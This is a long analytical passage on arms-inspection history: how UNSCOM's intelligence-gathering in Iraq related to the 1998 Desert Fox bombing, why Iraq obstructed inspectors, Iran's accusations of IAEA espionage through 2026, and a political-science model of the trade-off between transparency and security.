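Saddam Hussein relied on the same people to conceal things from inspectors and to protect him, so UNSCOM could not study the concealment without also learning about his security. Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, describes Abid Hamid Mahmoud, Saddam's chief of staff, as the head of both the concealment effort and Saddam's personal protection. Ritter said Mahmoud was one of only three people who knew where Saddam would spend the night.

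Lynch's American and UN sources said that US agencies had designed the eavesdropping to penetrate Iraq's security services and track Saddam's movements. Lynch could not establish whether they also meant it to bring him down. Ritter told Lynch that the inspectors knew "a hell of a lot" about presidential security but would "dump" anything about Saddam's personal safety. Yet Ritter had earlier admitted sharing collateral information about the Special Republican Guard with three governments. Both accounts could be true if he threw away reports of Saddam's whereabouts and kept what he learned about the Guard's routines. After March 1998 the NSA held the recordings, so nobody at UNSCOM could dump anything. Officials told Lippman and Gellman that Washington kept material that might help it to destabilise Saddam.

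The United States, which held the tapes of Saddam's bodyguards, was trying to overthrow him. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), a political science study that uses Iraq as a case, describes a covert American campaign to help his domestic opponents do so. It also cites reports that the CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. By the autumn of 1998 the aim was public. *Operation DESERT FOX* (Conversino, 2005) recounts that President Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which provided aid for opposition groups, on October 31 and said in November that regime change was official policy.

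### The Desert Fox target list

On December 15, 1998, Butler reported to the Security Council that Iraq had not given the full cooperation it had promised. He withdrew his inspectors, and the next night the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, a bombing campaign that lasted about seventy hours. The Arms Control Association says that the two governments gave the order on December 13, in anticipation of his report. The target list dated back to discussions in Washington in October.

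That last date comes from William Arkin, an American defence analyst who obtained the list and exchanged messages with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. He published a breakdown in the Washington Post on January 17, 1999, as *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*. Conversino later gave slightly different figures. The British government's own figures appear in *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the report of Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war.

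| Type of target | On the list (Arkin) | Hit (Arkin) | Struck (Conversino) | British count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defences | 34 | 24 | 32 | 27 |
| Command and control | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| "WMD security" | 18 | 18 | 18 | 30, including weapons industry |
| Weapons industry and production | 12 | 12 | 11 | included above |
| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Airfields | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Economic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
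| Total | 100 | 87 | 97 | 94 |

The figures in the air defence row probably differ because Conversino counts every place the two air forces attacked and Arkin counts only those they damaged.

The 18 sites labelled "WMD security" (WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction) on the American list were the headquarters, barracks and computer centre of the organisations that guarded Saddam and policed the country. American planners included them because the same organisations hid weapons. The British government went further and described 30 sites as involved in Iraq's weapons programmes, which equals the 12 weapons plants on the American list plus the 18 security sites.

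Arkin himself sorted the targets differently, counting 49 that belonged to the regime itself, 35 air defence sites, 13 connected with chemical and biological weapons or missiles, and three Republican Guard bases in the south. Some of these figures differ by one from the table printed beside his article. He did not itemise the 49, but the 38 command and security targets reach that total when combined with the six Republican Guard headquarters, the four helicopter bases and the oil installation near Basra, which he also treats as attacks on Saddam's hold on power. The exact number depends on how the targets are classified, but on any reasonable count the strikes hit far more of Saddam's security apparatus than of his weapons industry.

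### Whether inspectors' information chose the targets

Arkin wrote that the folders UNSCOM's planners had compiled on each building they meant to search became the basis of those that pilots and missile crews used in the December bombing. He named no source, and the supporting evidence is thin. Conversino, in an article for the US Air Force's Air University, also says that the bombing's planners benefited from what UNSCOM had gathered, but he relies heavily on Arkin. Lynch, writing eleven days before Arkin, thought it was unclear whether the eavesdropping had been used in targeting.

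The list alone cannot settle the question, because American planners had other ways of learning about many of these places. Air defences made up a third of the targets, and pilots patrolling the no-fly zones, the parts of Iraq where Iraqi aircraft could not operate, had studied them for years. The most dramatic allegation came from the reporter Seymour Hersh, in the New Yorker in April 1999. According to a summary that Drew Hamre sent to a mailing list, Hersh claimed that information collected through UNSCOM had helped the Americans to aim at Saddam personally. Saddam's sleeping quarters at Radwaniyah, outside Baghdad, were a main target on the first night. But American aircraft had already bombed them in 1991, when they stood first among the leadership targets, so planners would not have needed inspectors to find them, which weakens Hersh's claim.

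UNSCOM is a more likely source of information on the places that the Americans attacked for the first time in 1998. In the 1991 war they had hit only two installations connected with Saddam's protection, but the 1998 target list included about twenty, a fifth of the total. At Radwaniyah they aimed at the barracks of individual battalions of the Special Republican Guard. They also bombed Mahmoud's office, which was listed as the "Secretariat Presidential Building". UNSCOM could have supplied such details, since it had spent almost three years working out which units moved forbidden material and where they were based. Satellites, defectors and Israeli intelligence could have supplied some of them too. The increase in targets shows how much Washington had learned since 1991, but not where it got the information.

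The link to UNSCOM is easier to believe for the weapons plants, and it didn't require spying. UNSCOM's cameras monitored all the suspect missile plants on the list, and the British inquiry quotes a research institute that described the damaged missile facilities as "declared", meaning that Iraq had reported them. UNSCOM had also recorded which machines in the plants Iraq would struggle to replace. Arkin wrote that destroying those machines would set back any attempt to convert the plants to making banned long-range missiles. This seems to fit the complaint that governments use honest reports to pick targets.

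Another reason the list has so few weapons sites is that General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, would attack only places his staff had identified with a high degree of certainty. Arkin says this ruled out plants suspected of making chemical or biological weapons. The inspectors had spent years chasing the men who hid the weapons and knew a great deal about those men, but they could not say where any weapons were, and nobody yet knew that there were no large stockpiles to find.

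American officials acknowledged that they were bombing Saddam's guards and explained it as a way of helping inspections. In USIS's *Special DOD Briefing by Admirals Dec. 18* (1998), Admiral Wilson, the Joint Staff's director of intelligence, said the Special Republican Guard moved weapons around and kept Iraq one step ahead of UNSCOM. UNSCOM had discovered this itself, so even the public justification for the strikes drew on its work. The Independent pointed out that the same organisations were important to the regime's internal security, and suspected that Washington had a revolt or further military action in mind. The American defence secretary, William Cohen, said that a less stable regime "could be the consequence". His British counterpart, George Robertson, said more bluntly that the Republican Guard kept Saddam in power and that Britain wanted its men to know their comfortable life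 was under attack.

### What "scant value" meant

Less than three weeks after the bombing, officials told Lippman and Gellman that the intelligence Washington had kept for itself was of "scant value" in its campaign against the Iraqi government. But Arkin described an "unprecedented intelligence bonanza" from UNSCOM, and a senior official summed up the message of the strikes to Saddam as "we're inside your brain". Gellman's sources said the conversations between army commanders picked up through the camera relays were of considerable value to American military planners.

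The officials were talking about the approved eavesdropping on Saddam's security forces and the effort to destabilise him. They may not have meant to include the relays, which carried ordinary army traffic that would help anyone planning a war. They also had a reason to play the material down, since they were trying to rebut the charge that they had exploited a UN agency.

Judged by results, they had a point, since Saddam stayed in power. Arkin told Lynch that the bombing had probably made a coup harder by putting the regime's guards on alert. Zinni, however, said years later that the attack had left Iraq's leaders so dazed that a little more bombing might have brought a coup. Conversino calls this purely speculative and finds little evidence of a serious uprising. But Iraq's complaint was about what the Americans were doing with the information, and they could use it to attack Saddam without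 managing to bring him down.

### How UNSCOM ended

Iraq had turned against the inspectors well before the bombing of December 1998. That summer it made clear that it would no longer allow intrusive searches, and in October it broke with UNSCOM completely. In November Clinton called off air strikes at the last moment and the inspectors went back, but Iraq continued to obstruct them. After the December strikes Iraq said UNSCOM could return only with a new leader and a new structure. In the first week of January 1999, when American newspapers began reporting the eavesdropping, it ruled out all inspections. Tariq Aziz said that none would resume until the Security Council lifted its trade sanctions, which mainly affected Iraq's oil exports.

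The spying stories therefore did not cause the break, but they made it harder to repair, because UNSCOM depended on a Security Council already divided over it. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, reported that Russia and France had placed "political advisers" on UNSCOM's headquarters staff during 1998, and that people of other nationalities thought they were there to watch and influence the work. The bombing widened the split. Russia recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London. France stopped helping to patrol the no-fly zones, then joined Russia and China in asking for a full review of sanctions. Ritter told Weiner (1999), in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*, that the United States had "killed UNSCOM" with the attack. He was an angry former employee by then, but Russia was proposing to abolish UNSCOM.

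Early in 1999 a UN panel proposed a tougher monitoring system, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Security Council argued for most of the year. In December it passed Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). France, Russia and China abstained. According to the Washington Institute's *From UNSCOM to UNMOVIC* (2000), the Council lifted the ceiling on Iraq's oil exports and offered to suspend sanctions after 120 days of good cooperation. It also took a much larger part in running the inspectorate, which the institute says moved the emphasis from controlling Iraq to supervising UNMOVIC's chairman. Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC as well, and UN weapons inspectors did not return until late 2002.

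The United States also lost by this, because UNSCOM's cameras stopped working when its staff left. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that Desert Fox had badly damaged several missile plants but that missile work sped up once the inspectors had gone. Former Iraqi officials told the group that they had been satisfied with the outcome and that, if they had to live under sanctions, they would rather do so without inspectors.

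### Why Iraq obstructed

Iraq was obstructing inspectors years before UNSCOM began eavesdropping in 1996, so the eavesdropping cannot explain the early obstruction. In 1991 David Kay chased an Iraqi truck through Baghdad because it was carrying away nuclear equipment, and the siege of the agriculture ministry came a year later. Iraq refused until late 1993 to let UNSCOM survey the laboratories and factories that could make weapons, and until 1995 it denied having had a biological weapons programme.

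Inspectors found in the summer of 1991 that Iraq's chemical, missile and nuclear programmes were much larger than it had admitted. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq went on concealing parts of the nuclear programme, and most of the biological one, until Hussein Kamel's defection. Iraq could also have feared spies from the start, with some reason, since Ekeus had caught American team leaders reporting to Washington in 1991. But its secret weapons programmes are enough to explain why it lied to the inspectors.

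Iraq's later behaviour is harder to explain. After the defection it cooperated for several months and handed over important documents. In February 1996 it began stonewalling again, and the confrontations continued until UNSCOM left. Yet the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq by then had no forbidden stockpiles and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Iraq was turning inspectors away when it had little left to hide, and Weiner estimated that this had cost it perhaps $150 billion in oil revenue.

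Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was protecting himself. They take most of their evidence from the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who studied recordings and files that American forces captured in 2003, so their study does not independently confirm his. On the recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security. Iraq's refusals fit this argument, since almost all the visits it blocked were to places connected with Saddam's safety, such as his palaces and the offices of the Special Security Organization, which protected him and was also in charge of hiding weapons.

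The refusals alone would not prove much about Iraq's motive, since it would have kept inspectors out of a palace whether it was hiding weapons or Saddam there. The tapes are better evidence, because Saddam's men had no reason to invent a security motive when talking among themselves. The absence of stockpiles also suggests that the motive was security. The regime's fear was reasonable, too. Washington was supporting plots against Saddam, and in December 1998 it bombed the organisations that Iraq had tried to keep inspectors away from. Gellman concluded that Iraq's resistance had made intrusive methods necessary and that the Americans had used UNSCOM for espionage, so both sides had been telling the truth.

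The timing also fits, though not perfectly. In 1996 Iraq could see that inspectors had moved from weapons plants to the units around the president. That June, Ekeus and Tariq Aziz agreed on special rules for visiting places that Iraq considered sensitive for its national security, which suggests that Iraq objected more to the inspection of particular places than to inspection itself. But the stonewalling had started in February, a month before the first of the new surprise searches. Lynch's sources dated the start of the eavesdropping to February too, and Iraq is unlikely to have detected it so quickly.

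For a long time the usual explanation was that Saddam wanted his enemies to wonder whether he still had the weapons. The support for this comes partly from the FBI's notes of a conversation with him in June 2004, after his capture, which record that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about American retaliation for keeping inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman think that investigators who accepted this explanation misread him. It is also hard to reconcile with Iraq's repeated public claims to have disarmed. A state that wanted to frighten Iran with weapons it lacked would hardly keep announcing that it had none, unless it expected nobody to believe it. According to the same notes, Saddam thought that inspectors would in effect have shown Iran where to strike. This fear of what inspectors would reveal resembles the one on the tapes, except that the enemy was Iran.

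Reid Pauly, another political scientist, emphasises sanctions. He argues that Iraq expected them to stay whatever it did, so it had little to gain from cooperating. Washington gave Iraq reason to think so, because it had announced that it wanted a new regime and was therefore unlikely to reward the existing one for good behaviour. The preference that former officials expressed to the Iraq Survey Group fits this well. Pauly's account explains why Iraq was willing to lose UNSCOM altogether in 1998, but not why the worst confrontations happened at palaces and security offices. The regime's fear for its safety explains those better. The two motives could easily have worked together, because a government has little reason to accept dangerous inspections when it expects nothing in return.

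Coe and Vaynman claim more than this evidence allows when they write that, without the danger to the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. They report that Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent, thorough inspections would have prevented that. They also argue that enough inspectors could have satisfied Washington, and point out that the Iraq Survey Group searched the country at modest cost, but the group was working in a country that American forces had occupied. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, told Weiner in 1999 that disarming a country against its will meant occupying it.

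American leaders mostly took Iraq's refusals as proof that it had weapons, although some intelligence analysts warned that Saddam might also be protecting himself. After the inspectors left, little new evidence emerged to correct the mistake. In 2002 the US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons, a judgment that Coe and Vaynman say was based almost entirely on presumption. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise the analysts, because Iraq had hidden its programmes so well before 1995.

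## Accusations of spying against IAEA inspectors

The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years, and nobody has published evidence of spying by the agency comparable to the evidence about UNSCOM's camera relays. But governments under inspection have accused it of spying, Iran most persistently. Since June 2025 Iranian officials have accused inspectors of misconduct, claimed to have found devices on them, described the agency as an arm of Israeli intelligence, and argued that its findings help air forces. The published evidence for the first three complaints is weak. The fourth is harder to answer, because Israel and the United States have bombed sites that Iran had declared and inspectors had visited.

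The accusations multiplied around the time of a short war, whose dates appear in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On May 31, 2025, Rafael Grossi, who runs the agency, issued a critical report on undeclared nuclear material and activities in Iran. On June 12 the agency's 35-member Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which it accepts inspections. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on June 22, and the fighting stopped on June 24.

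### Inspectors whom Iran has turned away

A state may reject individual inspectors, and Iran has done so repeatedly. In June 2010 it barred two. Ali Akbar Salehi, who then ran Iran's atomic energy organisation, said they had filed a false report about equipment missing from a Tehran laboratory and had disclosed information too early. The IAEA stood by the report and said it had full confidence in both inspectors. Salehi's accusations fall short of espionage.

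In September 2023 Iran withdrew its permission for several more inspectors. Grossi said this removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country, and called the step disproportionate and unprecedented. Iran's foreign ministry said it was responding to the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which had criticised Iran at the board that week. Because Iran was retaliating against those governments, its decision is not evidence of misconduct by the inspectors.

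The best-documented case began in 2025 with a real mistake. On May 14 inspectors visited Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and used pages of its design information questionnaire, the form in which a state describes a plant to the agency. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), they should have left these pages in the agency's workplace at Fordow, but they took them to Vienna. The agency returned them on May 26 and expressed regret in a letter the next day. On August 14 Iran told the agency that two inspectors had breached the safeguards agreement and that it would no longer accept them.

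The agency called this unjustified. It acknowledged that the pages described some of the plant's interior, but said they contained nothing that compromised its security and that no breach of confidentiality had occurred. Iran has no way to check whether anyone copied the pages during those twelve days. American bombers attacked Fordow between the mistake and Iran's letter, and an attack like that would make any government look again at misplaced papers.

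The Pentagon had little need for those pages, though. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters after the attack that an American officer and a colleague had studied Fordow since 2009. They had watched the Iranians dig it and learned where its ventilation shafts were, and the bombers then aimed at those shafts. Caine had reason to publicize the US military's work, but the plant had been a known target for fifteen years before the inspectors mislaid the pages.

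### Chips in shoes and cameras on walls

In July 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chair of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said Iran had found "suspicious espionage chips" in the shoes of IAEA inspectors visiting nuclear sites. Kayhan, a newspaper close to the Supreme Leader, took up the claim and called on Iran to "blind the eyes of Mossad and the CIA". Iran International reported both statements in *'IAEA is eye of Mossad and CIA,' Supreme Leader's daily says* (2025). The broadcaster is based in London and hostile to the Iranian government, but here it was reporting public statements by officials and a state-aligned newspaper.

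Nabavian named no inspector, site or date in his reported remarks. The agency's September 2025 report to its board discusses the dispute over the Fordow documents but does not mention chips, so Iran had probably not raised them formally. The idea is not absurd, since UNSCOM's inspectors carried scanners in backpacks. But Iran searches and escorts visitors, and if it had found such a device, it would have had much stronger evidence than anything it has published.

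An earlier dispute over equipment began in June 2021, when saboteurs attacked a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran took down the IAEA's cameras there and said it was investigating whether the attackers had used them. Grossi called the idea absurd. Iran refused to let the agency install new cameras until that December, when the agency agreed to give Iranian security officials a sample camera and its technical details to examine. Iran then accepted the replacements. Letting a host examine a sample can settle a suspicion about equipment, but Iran still had to trust that the installed cameras were the same as the sample.

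### Who reads the agency's files

Iran has tried hardest to show that Israel controls or has penetrated the IAEA. In June 2025, days before the war with Israel, Iran's intelligence ministry said it had captured a large number of secret Israeli documents. The Tasnim news agency, which is linked to the Revolutionary Guards, claimed that the first of these documents showed Grossi coordinating with Israel and carrying out its orders. The Fars news agency cited sources who said that Israel had secretly received Iran's confidential correspondence with the IAEA. TASS relayed a more serious claim from Fars, that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

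The documents that Iran published supported none of this. They were mainly the correspondence of Merav Zafary-Odiz, a former Israeli envoy to the IAEA, about an academic panel discussion in November 2020, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. One email was about which subjects she was not free to discuss. Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025) also describes an apparent 2016 letter from her asking Grossi for a meeting. Grossi did not become head of the agency until December 2019, and ambassadors routinely ask for meetings.

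The papers may not be genuine. Amir Rashidi, a digital security specialist at the Miaan Group, an Iranian human rights organisation, pointed out that Iran had released screenshots, which omit the data showing when and where a file was created. The page numbers were in Persian-Arabic script, and Iranian hackers had broken into academic email accounts before.

In September 2025 the intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, made a different claim based on the same files. He said they contained photographs and personal details of Grossi and his family, and showed that Israel had been spying on the agency. Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reports that Iranian agencies published some of the pictures. Khatib's claim is more plausible than the June one, but the two are hard to reconcile. An intelligence service may watch its own agents, but surveillance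 of Grossi would suggest that Israel did not know what he was thinking. Photographs of Grossi, who often appears on television, do not prove surveillance. In the same address Khatib said Iran had given its missile units the coordinates of Israeli military sites found in the stolen files, and that the units had fired at some of them during the war. Iran accuses Israel of using IAEA documents in the same way.

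There is better evidence that Washington eavesdropped on an earlier head of the agency, Mohamed ElBaradei. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported, citing three US officials, that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for something that would help it remove him. ElBaradei had disputed American claims about Iraq's nuclear programme before the 2003 invasion. The officials said the administration had found no wrongdoing. The agency's spokesman replied that his colleagues had always assumed this kind of thing went on. ElBaradei won a third term in 2005 after Washington dropped its opposition.

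The sources were anonymous, as were those for UNSCOM's relays. If they were right, a member state was collecting a host country's private conversations with the agency without inside help. After 2004, Iran had to assume that whatever it told the director general by telephone might also reach Washington. Neither the inspectors nor any rule about their conduct could have prevented this.

Iran has also been accused of spying on the IAEA. In its report of May 31, 2025, the agency said that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents, which Grossi told reporters had happened some years before. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2022 that Iranian officials used internal agency papers to prepare answers to inspectors' questions. The newspaper's evidence came from a hostile intelligence service, since Israeli agents had taken the archive containing it from a Tehran warehouse,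 but the agency has since made the accusation itself. Such spying threatens inspection because a host that knows the questions in advance can tailor its answers.

In November 2026 the United States sought information more openly, offering up to $20 million, and possibly a new home abroad, for details of the Iranian nuclear programme's "facilities, equipment, and associated personnel", according to The Standard's *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' $20mn reward for nuclear info*. UA.News' *Iran urges UN, IAEA to condemn US $20m reward offer* reports that Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, asked Grossi to protect inspectors' data from intelligence services. Araghchi's worry is reasonable, because an IAEA employee with access to the files could try to claim the money as easily as an Iranian engineer. But a government that already received everything in the agency's files would have less need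 to offer a reward. Grossi declined to comment on the offer.

### Intelligence that governments give the agency

Hosts also object to information that travels the other way. In 1992 North Korea let IAEA inspectors into its nuclear complex at Yongbyon and declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, the explosive in many nuclear weapons, once, in 1990. Analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times and might therefore have had more plutonium than it declared.

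The United States then gave the agency satellite photographs of two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that seemed to hold waste from the work. Samples of the waste would have helped to show how much plutonium there was. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the head of the agency, demanded special inspections, which can go beyond declared sites. The agency's board looked at the American photographs in a closed meeting. North Korea answered that the sites were military and that the agency was acting for its enemy, the United States. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

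North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, a day before it took effect, but never allowed the special inspections. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors select fuel rods for analysis, which could have revealed the reactor's operating history. It left the IAEA that June. An agreement with the United States in October froze the reactor but did not resolve the question of the missing plutonium.

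North Korea was right that the agency had relied on American intelligence, but that did not mean the agency was working for the Americans. The inspectors had found the discrepancy in their own samples before they asked for access, and they used the photographs to decide where to look for an explanation. Inspectors had used the 1991 tip about Iraq's electromagnets in the same way. Relying on the photographs still gave Washington some influence, because a government that provides photographs chooses which ones to share, and the inspected country cannot examine their source.

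Iran makes a similar argument about Israel. Israel said in 2018 that it had taken 55,000 pages and 55,000 digital files from the Tehran warehouse, and Iran has complained ever since that the agency uses them in its reports, according to Iran International. After the agency's May 2025 report came out, Iran's foreign ministry said Israel had supplied false information for it, VOV World reported. Here too the agency had its own physical evidence. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and although forged documents could have led them there, they could not have produced the traces.

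Even honest use of a tip can benefit the government that supplied it. If Israel suspects a warehouse and the agency asks Iran about it, Israel can read about Iran's answer in the agency's next quarterly report and learn whether its suspicion was right, without sending an agent back. This can happen without anyone at the agency intending it. The agency can avoid it only by ignoring information about secret sites, which would make it useless against a government that has them.

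### How Iran closed its sites

In late June 2025 Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, which it accused of giving Israel and the United States intelligence that helped them attack nuclear facilities, sensitive sites and key people. The law, which President Masoud Pezeshkian signed on July 2, required the Supreme National Security Council to approve inspections. An anonymous Tehran analyst wrote in a commentary for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, that the law banned new cameras, inspectors' visits and reporting until Iran had guarantees for the safety of its sites and for its right to enrich uranium.

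The last inspectors left on July 4. The Stimson commentary calls this an expulsion, while the agency says it withdrew them because of the military attacks. Murphy reported for Reuters, in *IAEA pulls inspectors from Iran as standoff over access drags on*, that diplomats also feared for the inspectors' safety because Iranian officials and newspapers had denounced the agency so fiercely. The newspaper Kayhan had called for Grossi's arrest and execution. A judicial official, Ali Mozaffari, said that Iran might try him in absentia for helping the attackers. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, was more measured, writing to Grossi to threaten legal measures over his "inactions", meaning his failure to condemn Israel. Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats against Grossi.

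Grossi stood by his May report and denied that it had given diplomatic cover to the bombing. Iran's accusation about the report is political and does not depend on inspectors having spied. The board acted on the agency's finding, and Israel attacked the next morning. The timing looks suspicious to Iranians, but Israel could not have prepared an air campaign of that size overnight, and the agency had a duty to report what it found.

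In August Iran proposed that the agency request visits to undamaged facilities one at a time and negotiate separately over the bombed ones. The agency answered that the safeguards agreement remained in force, but offered to adapt its methods to Iran's security concerns. On September 9 Grossi and Araghchi signed an arrangement in Cairo that set out procedures for inspections and notifications at every declared facility. Inspectors then visited most of the undamaged facilities, but none of the bombed ones. On November 20 the board passed another resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo arrangement dead the same day. Nuclear Engineering International attributes its collapse to the UN sanctions reimposed that autumn, and neither explanation involves a new allegation of spying.

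In February 2026 Iran told the agency that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi attended talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva on February 17 and 26 and advised on verification. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The agency stopped its remaining work in Iran.

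An interim agreement between Washington and Tehran that June seemed to offer a way for inspectors to return. The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported Grossi's view that the agreement gave inspectors access, along with an Iranian deputy foreign minister's statement that there were no plans to let them in. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that Tehran would keep its key sites closed until a final deal, which the two governments never reached. Fighting resumed within a month of the agreement, mainly because of a dispute over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz (WTOP News, *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages*, 2026). The sixty days allowed for negotiations ran out on August 17 (The Indian Express, *The Iran-US MoU ends today*, 2026).

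In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. At a council meeting in October, Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access, which he called its legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). From the attacks of February 2026 until the end of November, inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station. Since June 2025 they had not seen the bombed plants or Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium when the war began, enough for about nine bombs after further enrichment.

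Iran has added to its conditions for inspections. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, an Arabic report of a press conference in November 2026, quotes Grossi as saying that the Cairo arrangement had dealt with Iran's worries about contamination and safety at the damaged sites, but that Iran now wanted a wider political agreement first. On November 29 Eslami said that the agency could not demand inspections until it condemned the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi is still accused of passing secrets to Israel and the United States, as Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* notes, but Iran's formal demands are about the war, sanctions and the agency's silence about the attacks. Proof that no inspector had ever spied would therefore probably not reopen the sites.

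### The bombed sites had been declared

Eslami makes a simpler argument that does not depend on spying. He says Iran had registered every nuclear facility the attackers hit, and the agency had inspected them continuously until the attacks. In his view, Iran did what the safeguards agreement required, and its enemies bombed the sites it had opened to inspectors. The agency could not prevent this, though resolutions of its general conference treat armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of international law.

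The agency's figures broadly support his account of the facts, with one exception. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. In June 2025 the attackers hit seven that contained nuclear material, as well as a reactor under construction at Khondab. Iran says they also hit a ninth, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which no inspector has seen. The agency had planned its first visit there for June 13, the day the bombing started, according to *ΟΗΕ*, a report in the Greek newspaper Proto Thema.

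That exception counts against the idea that the attackers chose their targets from the agency's files. The agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is. If Iran is telling the truth about the attack on it, the attackers learned its location from someone else. They also damaged the heavy water plant at Khondab, which the agency doesn't classify as a nuclear facility, and left 13 declared facilities alone. They chose the parts of the programme that could lead to a bomb. Western governments also knew about the two most important enrichment sites before inspectors went there. An Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French leaders announced the existence of Fordow in 2009, days after Iran hurriedly declared it.

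Inspections can still add detail that satellites miss, such as what goes on in each building and how much uranium is there. This information reaches more people than the agency intends, because newspapers often describe its confidential reports on Iran the same day it sends them to member states. On February 27, 2026, one day before the second round of attacks, Cyprus Mail (2026) covered such a report, which identified Isfahan as a place where Iran had stored near-bomb-grade uranium. The agency had been using commercial satellite images to watch vehicles at the entrance to the tunnels there. This information was clear enough to help an air force choose a target, and the American government received the report as a matter of routine.

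No published evidence shows that anyone used the agency's information about the Isfahan tunnels to plan an attack. The attacks the agency described in June 2026 were at Natanz, Bushehr and Khondab, and its account does not include the tunnels. Attackers may have left them alone because they were too deep to destroy, or may have hit them without the agency noticing. American planners could also buy the same satellite images and had much better ones of their own. Iran can show that the agency published useful information about a target, but not that the information affected an attack.

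The argument is strongest now that the plants are in ruins. The safeguards agreement would require inspectors at a bombed site to record what had survived and where the nuclear material was, which is also what an air force wants to know after a raid. Eslami has said that Washington and Israel want the visits for this reason, and Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November 2026 that the agency's request was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. There is no evidence that Grossi has such a purpose. But Donald Trump was still threatening new strikes, so an accurate report would have military value whatever its author intended. The Times of Israel's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that Iran has asked the agency to ensure that its information cannot be "disclosed, misused or exploited". The agency can discipline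 its own staff, but it cannot control how governments use reports they are entitled to read.

Iran would also have reason to keep inspectors away if it were moving its uranium somewhere secret or repairing its centrifuges. A government would refuse inspections and cite security whether it feared another raid or was building a bomb. Iraq's refusals in the 1990s were similarly ambiguous, and American leaders misread them. Grossi warned in November that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its material in peaceful use, and that this was bad for everyone, "starting with Iran".

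The new plant at Isfahan poses a risk to Iran whether or not it admits inspectors. While the plant's location stays secret, the agency cannot rule out that Iran is enriching uranium there, and suspicion of that kind has already helped to justify two bombing campaigns. If Iran admits the inspectors, they will learn where the plant is, and the governments that carried out those campaigns will learn what is inside from the agency's next report.

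## Why access that proves compliance also exposes the host

Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq is part of a larger argument that dilemmas like Iran's over the Isfahan plant explain why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. Two rivals that both stopped buying arms could save money and keep the same balance of power. The standard explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will secretly cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect, and they set out to explain why states so often refuse.

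"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the access that proves compliance can also weaken the host militarily, which it calls the transparency-security trade-off. The paper uses a mathematical model to show when this trade-off makes an agreement impossible.

### A game between a host and a monitor

The model has two states, a host that might arm and a monitor that wants to stop it. In each period, the monitor offers the host a share of something they both want, such as territory or influence. The host decides whether to let the monitor in, whether to accept the share, and whether to spend money on a secret weapons programme. Each period of spending has some chance of producing the weapon, and everybody knows once the host has it. The monitor can also stop bargaining and attack, or start an arms race, which costs both sides.

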